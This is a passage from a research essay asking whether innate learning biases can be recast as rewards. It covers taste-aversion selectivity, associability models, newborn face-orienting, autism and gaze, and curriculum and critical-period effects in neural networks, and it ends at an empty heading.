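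### Separate signals or innate expectations

Illness and shock might instead produce separate signals in the brain. Rats do react to them differently. Garcia argues that illness makes a rat dislike a flavour, so it gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor, whereas shock makes a flavour a sign of danger. In 1984 Miller played a noise to rats and put saccharin directly into their mouths. Rats trained with shock froze at the noise, and rats trained with illness gaped at the taste, but neither group showed the other's reaction. The selectivity is therefore not an artifact of measuring only how much rats drink.

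Separate signals are not enough, though. Navarro, in *RW1972*, gives the Rescorla–Wagner rule for several outcomes:

Δv(i, j) = α(i) β(j) (λ(j) − e(j))

Here v(i, j) is the strength of the link from cue i to outcome j, and e(j) is how strongly the cues present predict that outcome. Each outcome has its own error, but a cue has the same learning rate α(i) for every outcome. Taste and light therefore keep the same ratio for shock as for illness. The learner needs a separate rate for each cue-outcome pair to produce a crossover, as the table shows for cues that always appear together.

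| Learner | Taste, after illness | Light, after illness | Taste, after shock | Light, after shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, one rate per cue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two signals, one rate per cue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two signals, one rate per pair | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This explanation makes the bias even harder to rewrite as a reward, because the second signal and the extra learning rates are both part of the learner.

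Another possibility is that rats are born with expectations about what causes what. A rat might start out expecting that tastes may well predict illness, without yet knowing how strongly. The expectation has to be this indefinite. If a rat began life with a strong link from tastes to illness, it would expect illness from tastes before it had ever been ill. Its first illness would also surprise it less, so it would learn less.

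Statistics offers a way to turn such an expectation into a learning rate. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, begin with the *Kalman filter*, a method for tracking a quantity that may be changing from noisy observations. Its learning rate is

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the learner's uncertainty about the quantity, v is how fast the quantity changes and s is the random noise in each observation. To apply this to the rats, which is our own step, suppose v is 0 and s is 1. If a rat is very unsure how strongly a taste predicts illness, with w at 4, its learning rate is 0.8. If it is almost certain that a light has nothing to do with illness, with w at 0.25, its rate is 0.2. After one trial, the uncertainty about the taste falls from 4 to 0.8 and the rate falls to 0.44. An innate expectation of this kind therefore amounts to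 a learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome, one that falls as the rat gains experience.

Adult rats might have learned such expectations, because they have often felt the effects of food in the gut and have had less reason to connect lights with illness. Domjan and colleagues therefore tested rat pups, first at five days old and then at one day. At five days a pup's eyes and ears are still closed, so the experimenters used a smooth cardboard surface instead of a light. They gave the pups saccharin by mouth or placed them on the cardboard, then made them ill or shocked them. Illness produced an aversion to the taste but not to the cardboard, and shock did the opposite.

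Experience in the womb remains a possible explanation, but Domjan considers a strong genetic basis more plausible. The one-day-old pups learned to avoid the taste only if the injection came immediately, not 30 or 90 minutes later. The selectivity therefore appears before rats can connect a taste with illness much later.

### When associability changes with experience

The argument so far has kept each cue's learning rate fixed. In 1975 Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals come to learn more readily about cues that predict well. Chao, McGregor and Sanderson (2020), in *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning*, set out Mackintosh's rule, in which θ is a rate that depends on the outcome:

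ΔV(A) = α(A) θ (λ − V(A))

The associability α(A) rises if A's own error, |λ − V(A)|, is smaller than the error of the other cues present taken together, and falls otherwise. If A starts with a higher associability than B, it gains more strength on the first trial and so becomes the better predictor. A's associability then rises and B's falls, which widens the innate difference.

Each cue now has its own error, so the proof about fixed ratios no longer applies. Suppose first that the rates stay at 0.4 and 0.1 and that θ is 1. If the pair is repeatedly followed by a reward of 1, both strengths approach 1. A single reward of −1 then lowers A by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and B by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This leaves them at 0.2 and 0.8, the target that no reward could reach under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Further rewards of 1 then move both strengths back towards 1.

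If the learning rates can change, a reward can also influence associability. After one trial with a reward of 1, A has a strength of 0.4 and B has a strength of 0.1. If the next reward is 0.1, it matches B's strength exactly but not A's, so B gains associability and A loses it. A reward function that takes the strengths as input could repeat this as long as they differ. (Both examples are our own deductions.) In such a learner, a reward function could determine which cues the animal learns about, but only by giving rewards that no longer match what the animal needs.

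The evidence on whether animals follow Mackintosh's rule is contradictory, as Pearce and Bouton conclude. In some experiments, animals first learned that the colour of a pattern signalled a reward and the direction of its lines did not. They then learned faster about new colours than about new directions, as the rule predicts. But in a 1979 experiment, Geoffrey Hall and John Pearce gave rats 60 trials in which a cue came before a weak shock, then made the shock stronger. These rats learned more slowly than rats for which the cue was new, although the cue had been a good predictor of the weak shock.

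Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, therefore proposed that a cue loses associability once the animal can predict what follows it. Their rule for the change in strength is

ΔV(A) = S(A) α(A) λ

where S(A) depends on the intensity of the cue, and α(A) equals the size of the shared error, |λ − ΣV|, the last time the cue appeared. Once a cue predicts a weak shock accurately, its associability is near zero, so the first stronger shock teaches the rat almost nothing. The model also predicts that leaving out the shock will restore associability by surprising the rat. Pearce and Hall confirmed this with a tone. Rats that heard it twice without a shock, just before the shock became stronger, learned as fast as rats that had been trained with a light instead.

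Under this rule, rewards can raise or lower a cue's associability, but they can't favour one of two cues that always appear together. The associability of both cues comes from the same error, so their strengths change in the fixed ratio of S(A) to S(B). The first trial may be an exception, because the model doesn't specify the associability of a new cue. To favour one cue, a reward would again need trials on which the cues appear apart.

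Whether a reward can redirect learning within a pair therefore depends on whether cues have their own errors or share one. Blocking doesn't settle this, because it can be explained by a shared error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, or by a loss of attention, as in Mackintosh's. Pearce and Bouton think it probably has several causes. In experiments with people, Chao and colleagues found both of the effects that the two theories of associability describe. People later learned more about the cues with uncertain outcomes when there were few of them, but more about the cues that had predicted well when many cues had uncertain outcomes. Both effects seemed to depend on each cue's own relationship with the outcomes, not on how well the cues predicted in combination.

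Good prediction may not be enough to attract attention either. Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022), in *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, showed 18 people groups of three letters and asked which of two target letters was present. One of the other letters always appeared with the same target, and another appeared equally often with both. People learned which letters went together but did not look longer at the predictive letter than at the unpredictive one. In later experiments, participants came to prefer the predictive letter only when it came before the target and they had to respond before the target appeared.

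Piray and Daw suggest that the two classic theories describe responses to different kinds of unpredictability. If outcomes vary at random around a steady average, each one carries little information and the learning rate should fall. If the average itself is changing, recent outcomes matter more and the rate should rise. A reward function could therefore lower or raise learning rates by making rewards vary in one way or the other, provided that the learner already adjusts its rates in this way.

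None of these changes can explain the crossover between taste and light, because they come too late. In 1977 Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton gave some rats an unexpected second shock on the first trial with a new pair of cues. The extra shock did not increase learning on that trial, but it did on the next. Miller and Domjan's rats showed the crossover after a single trial, so even before that trial they must have been more ready to connect tastes with illness and lights with shock.

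## Is a bias in where to look the same as a reward for looking?

The rats in Garcia and Koelling's experiment couldn't choose between cues, because a single lick produced all of them. An animal that can turn its head has some choice in what it learns about, and evolution can influence that choice by making it look at some things more than others.

Psychologists use the word *attention* for three things. Suppose a baby lies between a face and a hanging toy. It may turn its eyes or head towards the face, which is an action. If it can see both when something pleasant happens, it may learn more about the face than about the toy, which is a difference in associability. Its senses may also filter out the toy, so that no information about it reaches the parts of the brain that learn. The filter is part of the architecture, and a reward can't restore what it removes. Turning the eyes is the most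 promising of the three to rewrite as a reward, because a reward can strengthen it like any other action.

### Teaching infants to look

Researchers who scan monkeys' brains often rely on this. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) rewarded young monkeys with juice for looking at the centre of a screen.

Human infants can also learn whom to look at. In *The ontogeny of face recognition* (2001), a researcher sat facing each of 140 infants, aged 9 or 12 weeks, for three and a half minutes. She either smiled and looked into the infant's eyes or looked above its forehead, and she gave some infants sugar solution. Afterwards the infants could look at her or at a stranger. Calm infants preferred her only if they had received both sugar and eye contact. Crying infants formed no preference, although the sugar and eye contact stopped their crying.

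Seeing a face may itself be a reward. In *Newborns Form "Prototypes" in Less Than 1 Minute*, newborns could control which faces they saw by sucking. They preferred a blend of faces they had already seen to a blend of unfamiliar ones. A reflex that only turned their eyes would not explain why they sucked to see a picture.

The simplest way to recast the bias toward faces as a reward is to reward the infant whenever a face-like pattern is at the centre of its gaze. This reward is Markov, and it would lead a learner with no initial preference to look at faces more than at other things.

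### Faces in the first hour

A bias in where to look is hard to rewrite as a reward because a reward can't affect behaviour before the first update. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes. The infants moved their eyes and heads to follow a moving face pattern more than either of two scrambled versions or a blank. Morton and Johnson (1991) point out in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* that the delivery staff and experimenters had worn partial face masks.

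Newborns learn quickly from rewards, but probably not within nine minutes of birth. In *Classical conditioning in newborn humans 2-48 hours of age* (1984), Blass, Ganchrow and Steiner stroked infants' foreheads and then gave them sugar solution. After 18 two-minute trials, 36 minutes in all, these infants responded to stroking with much more head-turning and sucking than infants who had received the sugar at varying delays. A nine-minute-old infant would have had time for only four trials, even if training had begun at birth.

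Morton and Johnson describe a replication with 24 newborns whose average age was 37 minutes. The experimenter didn't know which pattern she was moving. The infants' eyes followed a face pattern through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank outline through 21. The features added 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face added another 8. *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* reports a second replication at another maternity hospital.

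Other teams had less success. In 1983 Daphne Maurer and Young found that newborns' eyes followed a face further than a badly scrambled one, but not further than a moderately scrambled one. How far they turned their heads did not differ between the patterns. Easterbrook and colleagues (1999), in *Faceness or complexity*, tested 59 newborns less than two days old. Most showed no preference between two face-like patterns, although they followed a row of features, a single eye or a single mouth less far than the face-like patterns. The team concluded that general properties of newborn vision explained the results.

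Researchers also disagree about what attracts newborns to these patterns. Turati and colleagues (2002) found that newborns preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, and did not prefer a face to a non-face that was equally top-heavy. But in a 1987 experiment by Kleiner, 48 infants averaging 1.7 days old spent 69 per cent of their looking time on a face rather than on a pattern with the same mix of coarse and fine detail arranged differently. Morton and Johnson found that a checkerboard designed to suit newborn vision attracted infants more than a face did, but Umilta, Simion and Valenza, in *Newborn's Preference for Faces*, found that infants turned to a face even when it was beside a non-face with ideal sensory properties.

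An innate face detector could be crude and still useful. Morton and Johnson suggest that three dark blobs in the right places might be enough, because the detector only has to pick out a parent's face from an infant's usual surroundings. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns, according to the review *Face detection mechanisms*.

Evidence from before birth is weaker. For *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli* (2017), Reid, Dunn and colleagues shone patterns of lights through the wall of the uterus. They analysed data from 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy and reported that the fetuses turned more towards a face-like arrangement than an inverted one. *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, by Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues, identified three substantial problems with the study.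 In *Response to Scheel et al*, Reid's team stood by its conclusions but agreed that replication by another laboratory would be the best test.

Within a few days of birth, learning affects which faces newborns prefer. In *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?* (2026), Damon, Laboissière and colleagues showed adult and newborn faces to White infants aged two to five days. The 21 infants who saw upright White faces preferred the adult faces, with an effect of 0.95 standard deviations. The 22 who saw Chinese faces showed no such preference, and neither did the 23 who saw White faces upside down. The team attributes the preference to familiarity. But the experiment compared faces with other faces, days after birth, so it doesn't explain why a nine-minute-old infant would follow a face pattern.

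Looking should also change differently with age depending on whether it is driven by a reward or an innate bias. As our own example, suppose a newborn chooses between looking at a face and looking at something else, using the same exponential rule as the lever-pressing rats and a learning rate of 0.1. The table compares a fixed reflex, a starting value of 1 for looking at faces with no reward, and a starting value of zero with a reward of 1 for each look at a face.

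| Looks at faces so far | Fixed reflex | Starting value only | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 59% | 66% |
| 20 | 73% | 53% | 71% |
| 50 | 73% | 50% | 73% |

If newborns learned to look at faces because it was rewarding, their preference should grow with age. Morton and Johnson found no sign that it did. Among 41 infants between 20 and 126 minutes old, the correlation between age and preference was −0.20, which could easily be chance. Among 20 infants up to about 42 hours old, it was −0.50, so older infants tended to show less preference. Reward could explain this only if the infants had finished learning before the tests began and something else then weakened the preference.

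### How a passing bias can have lasting effects

The newborn preference soon fades. Morton and Johnson describe an experiment in which infants sat in a slowly rotating chair and had to keep turning their eyes and heads to see a picture. Infants about five weeks old followed a face further than three other patterns, but those in the group aged 34 to 43 days showed no significant preference when analysed separately. Neither did infants of 10 or 19 weeks.

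When the picture was straight ahead and the experimenters measured looking time, five-week-olds looked equally long at every pattern, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. Morton and Johnson therefore proposed two mechanisms. One turns newborns towards faces, and the other learns what faces look like but doesn't affect where infants look until they are about two months old. The first mechanism supplies the second with faces to learn from.

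*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes the same process in terms of training data. A detector beneath the cortex turns the infant's eyes towards faces, so the cortex receives more images of faces and learns about them faster. The cortex keeps what it has learned after the detector stops controlling the eyes.

If the cortex learns only from the images it receives, it doesn't matter whether a reflex or a reward moved the eyes, which helps the case for rewriting the bias as a reward. The newborn with the reflex in the table needs an average of 1,368 glances to see a face a thousand times, and the newborn with only the reward needs 1,373. So a reward can fail to reproduce the first glance and still provide almost the same data. The reward-only newborn's delay grows as learning gets slower, to about 336 glances at a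 learning rate of 0.001.

### A cue for finding hands

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, gave a computer program one simple cue and tested whether it could learn to find hands in video without human labels. Hands vary in shape and often don't stand out, and the general object-detection methods of the time did not learn to find them unaided. The cue was a *mover event*, in which a moving part of the picture touches a still part and makes it move or change. The program could detect such an event, such as a hand picking up a cup, without first being able to recognize hands or cups.

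The program used about 65 minutes of video of people moving about and handling objects. About 65 per cent of the image patches that the cue selected contained hands. Three alternative cues (visually striking regions, likely objects, and features typical of people) each selected hands less than 2 per cent of the time.

After training on these patches, the program was right 97 per cent of the time when it identified a hand, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something. It then tracked each of these hands for up to two seconds to collect other poses, and learned where hands are in relation to the face and body. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a version trained on human labels.

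The program used the same cue to learn to judge where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program stored a picture of the person's face at the start of each mover event, along with the direction from the face to the event. To judge a new face, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar faces. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same pictures.

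We can only infer from how the program learned whether a reward for looking at mover events would have worked as well, because the program analysed whole frames and had no movable eyes. A learner with movable eyes and such a reward would look at mover events and therefore see many hands. But the cue also provided labels, because the program treated the patches the cue selected as examples of hands and nearby patches as counterexamples.

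A reward can supply some of this information. A learner that estimates the value of looking at each patch would learn to value patches that resemble grasping hands. But it would have no reason to value a resting hand, because a resting hand doesn't move anything. This could be solved if the reward continued for two seconds after each event while the learner followed the hand, but the reward would then depend on history.

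For gaze, a reward gives less information than a label. If a person could be looking in any of 12 directions, a mover event shows the program the right one immediately. A learner rewarded only for looking the right way needs 6.5 attempts on average to find it, provided it never repeats a wrong guess. It could still learn eventually. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, which confirmed a robot model's prediction in human infants, concludes that a simple learning mechanism with structured input may be enough for gaze following.

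*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* treats cues like Ullman's as cost functions that the brain generates for itself. A cost function is a quantity that learning reduces, so this resembles rewriting the cues as rewards. But a reward is a single number, so it can't correct each part of a network's output separately, as a label can.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Arcaro and colleagues tested how much the brain depends on what an animal sees. They raised three macaques without letting them see a face. The staff wore welders' masks but handled and played with the monkeys several times a day. Four other macaques grew up normally.

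By 200 days of age, all the normally reared monkeys had *face patches*, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. In the other three, these responses were weak, variable or absent. Their brains did have areas for hands, bodies and scenes, in roughly the usual places.

The two groups of monkeys also looked at different things. Starting when the monkeys were 90 days old, the researchers showed them pictures that included 19 with both faces and hands. All four normally reared monkeys looked more at the faces, and the other three all looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that each group had learned what mattered in its surroundings. This supports the recast because it suggests that ordinary experience of reward can create a strong looking preference within a few months, without an innate bias towards the target.

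They also conclude that monkeys have no innate tendency to look at faces, but the evidence for this is weaker. They avoided showing faces to the deprived monkeys before 90 days. The human preference has faded by about six weeks, so a similar preference in monkeys could have disappeared before the first test. A critic suggested that an innate preference might need experience of faces to survive, and the team replied that such a preference would be hard to distinguish from a learned one. Livingstone (2018), a member of the team, accepted in a later letter that circuits beneath the cortex might drive early face looking, but rejected an innate face template.

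We can't tell from the missing face patches whether a reflex or a reward normally directs monkeys' eyes to faces, because neither would have had any effect with no faces to see. The team's later review, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, reports that the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys had seen faces. It suggests this was due to either a critical period or a lasting difference in what the monkeys looked at. Rewarding them for looking at faces might have helped if the difference was in looking, but would have come too late if a critical period had ended.

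Artificial networks depend less on seeing faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The network could still categorise faces and tell them apart without significant deficits. It also developed a group of units that responded selectively to faces, though these were less specialised than usual. A network can therefore learn something about faces from other images, so a difference in what a learner looks at need not produce an equal difference in what it knows.

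### Less looking at faces in autism

By 12 months, autistic toddlers turn less often towards faces or in response to their name than toddlers with other developmental delays, according to *Reward processing differences in autism*. This could give them fewer opportunities to learn social skills. The *social motivation hypothesis* attributes the difference to weaker social reward, while other accounts attribute it to differences in cognition.

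Some evidence supports the reward account. Autistic children have less reward-related brain activity than other children when they expect social information, as *Unique models of embodied cognition and eco-social niches* notes. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* cites studies in which autistic people looked less at others and reported less pleasure in friendships and social situations.

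But these findings don't establish which difference came first. A child who rarely looks at faces has fewer chances to learn that a smile comes before comfort or play, so weak social reward could result from looking less. *Autistic Traits and Psychosocial Predictors of Depressive Symptoms* adds that earlier research often failed to separate turning towards people, enjoying their company and maintaining relationships. A single brain difference might also affect both looking and reward. *Translational research approach to social orienting deficits in autism* examines a pathway between the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes, and the ventral tegmental area, which is part of the reward system.

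Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, argue that people who look at others less aren't necessarily less interested in them. They offer other explanations for four behaviours that researchers have taken as signs of low social interest: little eye contact, little pointing, repetitive movements and repeating other people's words. Some autistic people find it hard to follow what someone is saying while looking at them, according to the Medical Xpress article *Autistic people do want to socialize, they may just show it differently* (2018). Akhtar suggests that they may look away to pay attention.

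*Social motivation in autism*, a critique of their paper, accepts that many autistic people find eye contact unpleasant but disputes their wider conclusion. Discomfort with eye contact also doesn't obviously explain why toddlers turn less when they hear their names.

Looking time can't settle the dispute, because two children can look equally often while differing in how much the other person interests them. Suppose the value of looking at someone's eyes is the child's interest in the person minus the discomfort of eye contact. A child with an interest of 5 and a discomfort of 4 would look as often as a child with an interest of 1 and no discomfort. If they could listen without looking, the first child would value the conversation five times as much. *Functional Connectivity During Social Reward Processing in Autistic and Neurotypical Adolescents* calls the social-reward account controversial.

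### When a reward for looking is enough

A reward can replace an orienting bias only if the animal can learn the act in time. A human baby whose parents feed and carry it can probably make several hundred undirected glances without harm, but a chick that has to follow its mother soon after hatching has less time to learn where to look.

The reward system must also already be able to detect the target. A reward for seeing faces requires a face detector just as a reflex does, so moving the detector into the reward system doesn't shorten the genetic instructions for building it.

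The learner must also recognise the target before turning towards it. Newborns follow a moving pattern in jumps, moving their eyes only once it is about 10 degrees to one side. Kleiner's experiment found a preference for faces with the two pictures about 50 degrees apart, whereas an earlier experiment with pictures 30 degrees apart found none. Morton and Johnson therefore tentatively conclude that the preference depends on what newborns see at the edge of their vision. If a learner can't tell a face from a toy there, a reward that arrives after its eyes have moved can teach it to keep looking at a face, but not which way to turn.

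Finally, the reward must lead the animal to gather the same data as the reflex would. A reflex may only turn the eyes, but a reward also encourages an infant to keep looking, move closer or suck to see another picture. An infant with the reward could therefore see more of faces and less of everything else than one with the reflex. To match the reflex, the reward would have to depend on how long the infant had already been looking, and shrink once that was long enough.

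## Can a reward reproduce the effects of timing?

A reward for looking at faces might have come too late for the monkeys raised without seeing faces, if a critical period had already ended. Development can control timing in three ways. It can change what an animal finds rewarding as it grows older. It can change the order in which experiences arrive, as when a baby's vision is blurry before it becomes sharp. It can also limit when learning can happen, in the whole brain or in a single pathway.

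### Rewards that change with age

If the reward function may depend on age, it can include a reward that changes with age. Behaviour follows such a change with a delay. Suppose exploring stops being rewarding at some age, and the value the animal has learned for it falls from 1 towards 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After ten more tries, the animal still values exploring at 0.35. To change behaviour by a certain age, a reward must therefore change earlier. Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards did this when they began to penalise a favourite object just before it lost its value.

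*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* added three bonuses to the task reward:

r = task reward + 0.003 × [w₁(t) × agency + w₂(t) × novelty + w₃(t) × reactivity]

The agency bonus is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, its direction or what it is carrying. The novelty bonus is 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state. The reactivity bonus rises towards 1 as the agent gets closer to the goal. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ change with t, the time since training began.

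Four search methods each chose a schedule of weights for two tasks. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In KeyCorridor, it must fetch a key from one room and a ball from another, locked room. The table gives the average return of ten agents trained with each reward.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule found by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
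| Schedule found by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule found by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule found by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

The gains are small and uncertain. The study did no significance tests, but if we treat the runs as independent, the best gain on DoorKey is about 1.5 standard errors and the best gain on KeyCorridor about 0.7. Two schedules averaged 0.266 on KeyCorridor, but with each of them, seven of the ten agents scored zero. The searches on that task also found nothing better than the best of their first random candidates.

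The order of agency, novelty and reactivity imitates mammalian development, in which newborns discover that they can make things happen, infants seek out new things, and adolescents respond strongly to rewards. Agents with this schedule failed both tasks, and every schedule found by search began with novelty as the largest component. But this is weak evidence against the biological order, because agents with equal weights throughout also failed. The bonuses themselves may have caused these failures. An agent can keep collecting the agency and reactivity bonuses without finishing the task, because neither bonus is the change in a potential. The reactivity bonus also uses a distance to the goal that ignores walls, so it can draw an agent to the wrong side of a wall and away from the key.

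### When a learner forgets the order

If a learner keeps a separate value for each action, early experience fades. Each update with learning rate α keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old value, so after n more updates, earlier experience has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is half a per cent after 50 updates. If the learning rate is instead 1/n on the nth update, the value is the average of all the outcomes so far, and their order makes no difference.

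The effects of early experience fade completely only if later experience leads to a single solution. When the two cues always appeared together, there were many solutions, because any pair of strengths that added up to 1 predicted the outcome perfectly. In such cases, the learner's starting point can determine which solution it reaches, and early experience changes the starting point for later learning.

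Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, compared the two situations by training networks to fill in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns from only some of its entries. We can think of the entries as 100 people's ratings of 100 films. In the final task, each rating depended on five traits of the person and five of the film. Some networks first trained on a different table, whose ratings depended on ten traits.

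The networks multiplied several weight matrices together. Such a network tends to find a solution with few traits when it starts from small weights. With 2,000 known ratings, a network with three matrices still found a good solution if the task changed within about 10,000 rounds of training, before it had learned many of the first table's traits. If the task changed later, the network kept too many traits and predicted the missing ratings less well, even after another 30,000 rounds. With 4,000 known ratings, it ended up with exactly five traits no matter when the task changed. Starting with a table of two traits did no harm.

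The first task also did more harm when the network was deeper, with three matrices instead of two. With a single matrix it had no effect, but only because the network never changed its predictions for ratings it hadn't seen, so they were equally bad with or without the first task.

### A task that is easier in the right order

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) distinguishes changing which examples a learner sees from changing their order. It cites a 2021 demonstration that an attacker can degrade or manipulate a model just by reordering its training data. The right order can also help learning, and this has been proven for one kind of task.

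Imagine a row of 100 switches. Five of them control a light, and flipping any of the five switches the light between on and off. The learner sees many settings of the switches and has to predict whether the light is on. If we write each switch and the light as +1 or −1, the light is the product of the five relevant switches. Mathematicians call this a *parity* function.

When every switch is equally likely to be up or down, no single switch gives any information about the light. Now suppose that most switches are at +1, with an average of μ. If k switches control the light, the covariance between a relevant switch and the light, which measures how far they vary together, is

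μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹

With μ at 0.98 and five relevant switches, the covariance is about 0.037 for a relevant switch and zero for an irrelevant one, so a learner can find the relevant switches one at a time. If only one setting in a hundred is of this *sparse* kind and the learner sees all the settings in random order, the difference in covariance is a hundred times smaller.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that seeing the sparse examples first can reduce the number of training steps needed. Let d be the number of switches, and suppose fewer than one example in d⁴ is sparse. A network that trains on the sparse examples first needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Without that order, any fully connected network of similar size needs at least about d² steps. For 100 switches, that is roughly 100 steps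 against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof assumes that at least six switches are relevant and that random noise disturbs every update. It also assumes that the ordered network trains one layer at a time with a specially chosen measure of error. The result for unordered training further assumes that each update averages over a very large number of examples, about 10¹⁶ for 100 switches. There is no proof that unordered training fails without the noise.

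Abbe and colleagues also tested an ordinary network with four hidden layers, training all its layers together. When the sparse examples came first, the network needed the same number of steps however rare they were, whereas in random order it needed more steps when they were rarer. But putting the sparse examples first slowed learning when they made up half the data, and it hardly helped with a function that added a product of two switches to a product of six.

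Other results set similar limits. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, proved that for another class of functions, dividing training into any fixed number of stages does not help. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that the earlier proofs needed specially designed data, architectures or training methods, and studies the benefit of ordered training in models that have already had general training. The best order can also depend on the learning rate. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) analyses a model in which easy-to-hard became the best order in every case considered once the learning rate was adjusted to suit it.

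We deduce that a learner-reading reward could impose this kind of order if the learner changes only in response to prediction errors. While the animal is young, the reward function would set the outcome of every non-sparse example equal to the animal's own prediction. As with a single cue, this cancels the error, so the animal learns only from the sparse examples and makes the same updates as an animal that sees those examples first. But if one example in a hundred is sparse, the animal has to experience about 100 examples for each one it learns from.

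### Seeing less at first

A reward can make an animal ignore an experience, but it can't blur a sharp image. Human newborns have blurred vision, weak colour vision and poor sensitivity to contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human vision by gradually changing a network's training images from what a newborn sees to what a 25-year-old sees.

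They then showed the network pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of an aeroplane filled with elephant skin. Adults choose the category matching the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A standard network did so 34 per cent of the time, and a network trained on the developmental images did so 83 per cent of the time. The second network recognised ordinary images slightly less well. Most of the effect came from contrast. In a smaller version of the experiment, changing contrast alone raised the figure to 73 per cent, while changing sharpness alone raised it to only 41 per cent.

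When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages, the network relied less on shape than it did with the natural order, so the variety of images does not fully explain the effect. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) likewise found that networks coped better with corrupted images after training on an infant-like sequence.

A reward for looking at large, high-contrast objects might give a young animal some of the experience that blurred vision gives a newborn. But the animal would need such objects around it, and it would still see fine detail. The newborn's blur comes from the eye and the rest of the visual system, so it is part of the architecture.

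### Lasting damage from early blur

Poor early vision can also do harm if it lasts too long. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognise small photographs, which they blurred for the first part of training to imitate a cataract. Every network then trained on sharp images for another 160 *epochs*, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted more than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only sharp images, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began about 30 epochs into training, and little or none when it began late.

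Early in training, neither turning the images upside down nor swapping the category names had a lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that images contain no fine detail. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

Achille and colleagues showed that the critical period was not simply caused by a falling learning rate, since a network with a constant rate also had one. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the damage from early blurred images but found that it depended heavily on the learning rate. In the standard procedure, the rate falls by 3 per cent every epoch, so a network that first sees sharp images after 140 epochs learns from them at 1.4 per cent of its original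 rate. When Pawlak reset the rate to its original value at that point, most of the damage disappeared. The higher the new rate, the better the network recovered. A low constant rate, like the one Achille and colleagues used, may therefore also prevent a network from recovering. Recovery was less complete when the blur had affected only some categories of image.

Reinforcement learners are also sensitive to early experience. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) credits Nikishin and colleagues with showing this in 2022, and adds that early penalties can discourage an agent from exploring. Resetting the agent can help, but it also led to many more failures during training in a test with one common kind of agent. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated four-legged runner and a simulated humanoid walker with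 noisy senses. Very early in training, their networks lost most of their ability to learn, but they lost less after each reset. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) tries to identify the epoch at which a network's critical period occurs, which earlier work had placed only roughly.

Not all learners develop critical periods by themselves. People find it harder to learn a second language after early childhood, and they rarely lose a first language that they stop hearing after that age. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* that language models did not show these effects from experience alone, but did when the researchers made them less plastic partway through training.

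As with a single cue, a reward can imitate a change in the overall learning rate if the whole network learns from one prediction error. Pawlak's reset raised the learning rate from 1.4 per cent of its original value back to that value. A learner-reading reward would do much the same if it made every error 71 times as large. This is our deduction, because the image experiments used labels, not rewards. A learner-reading reward could also stop learning in the whole network by cancelling every error.

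### Two pathways that share one error

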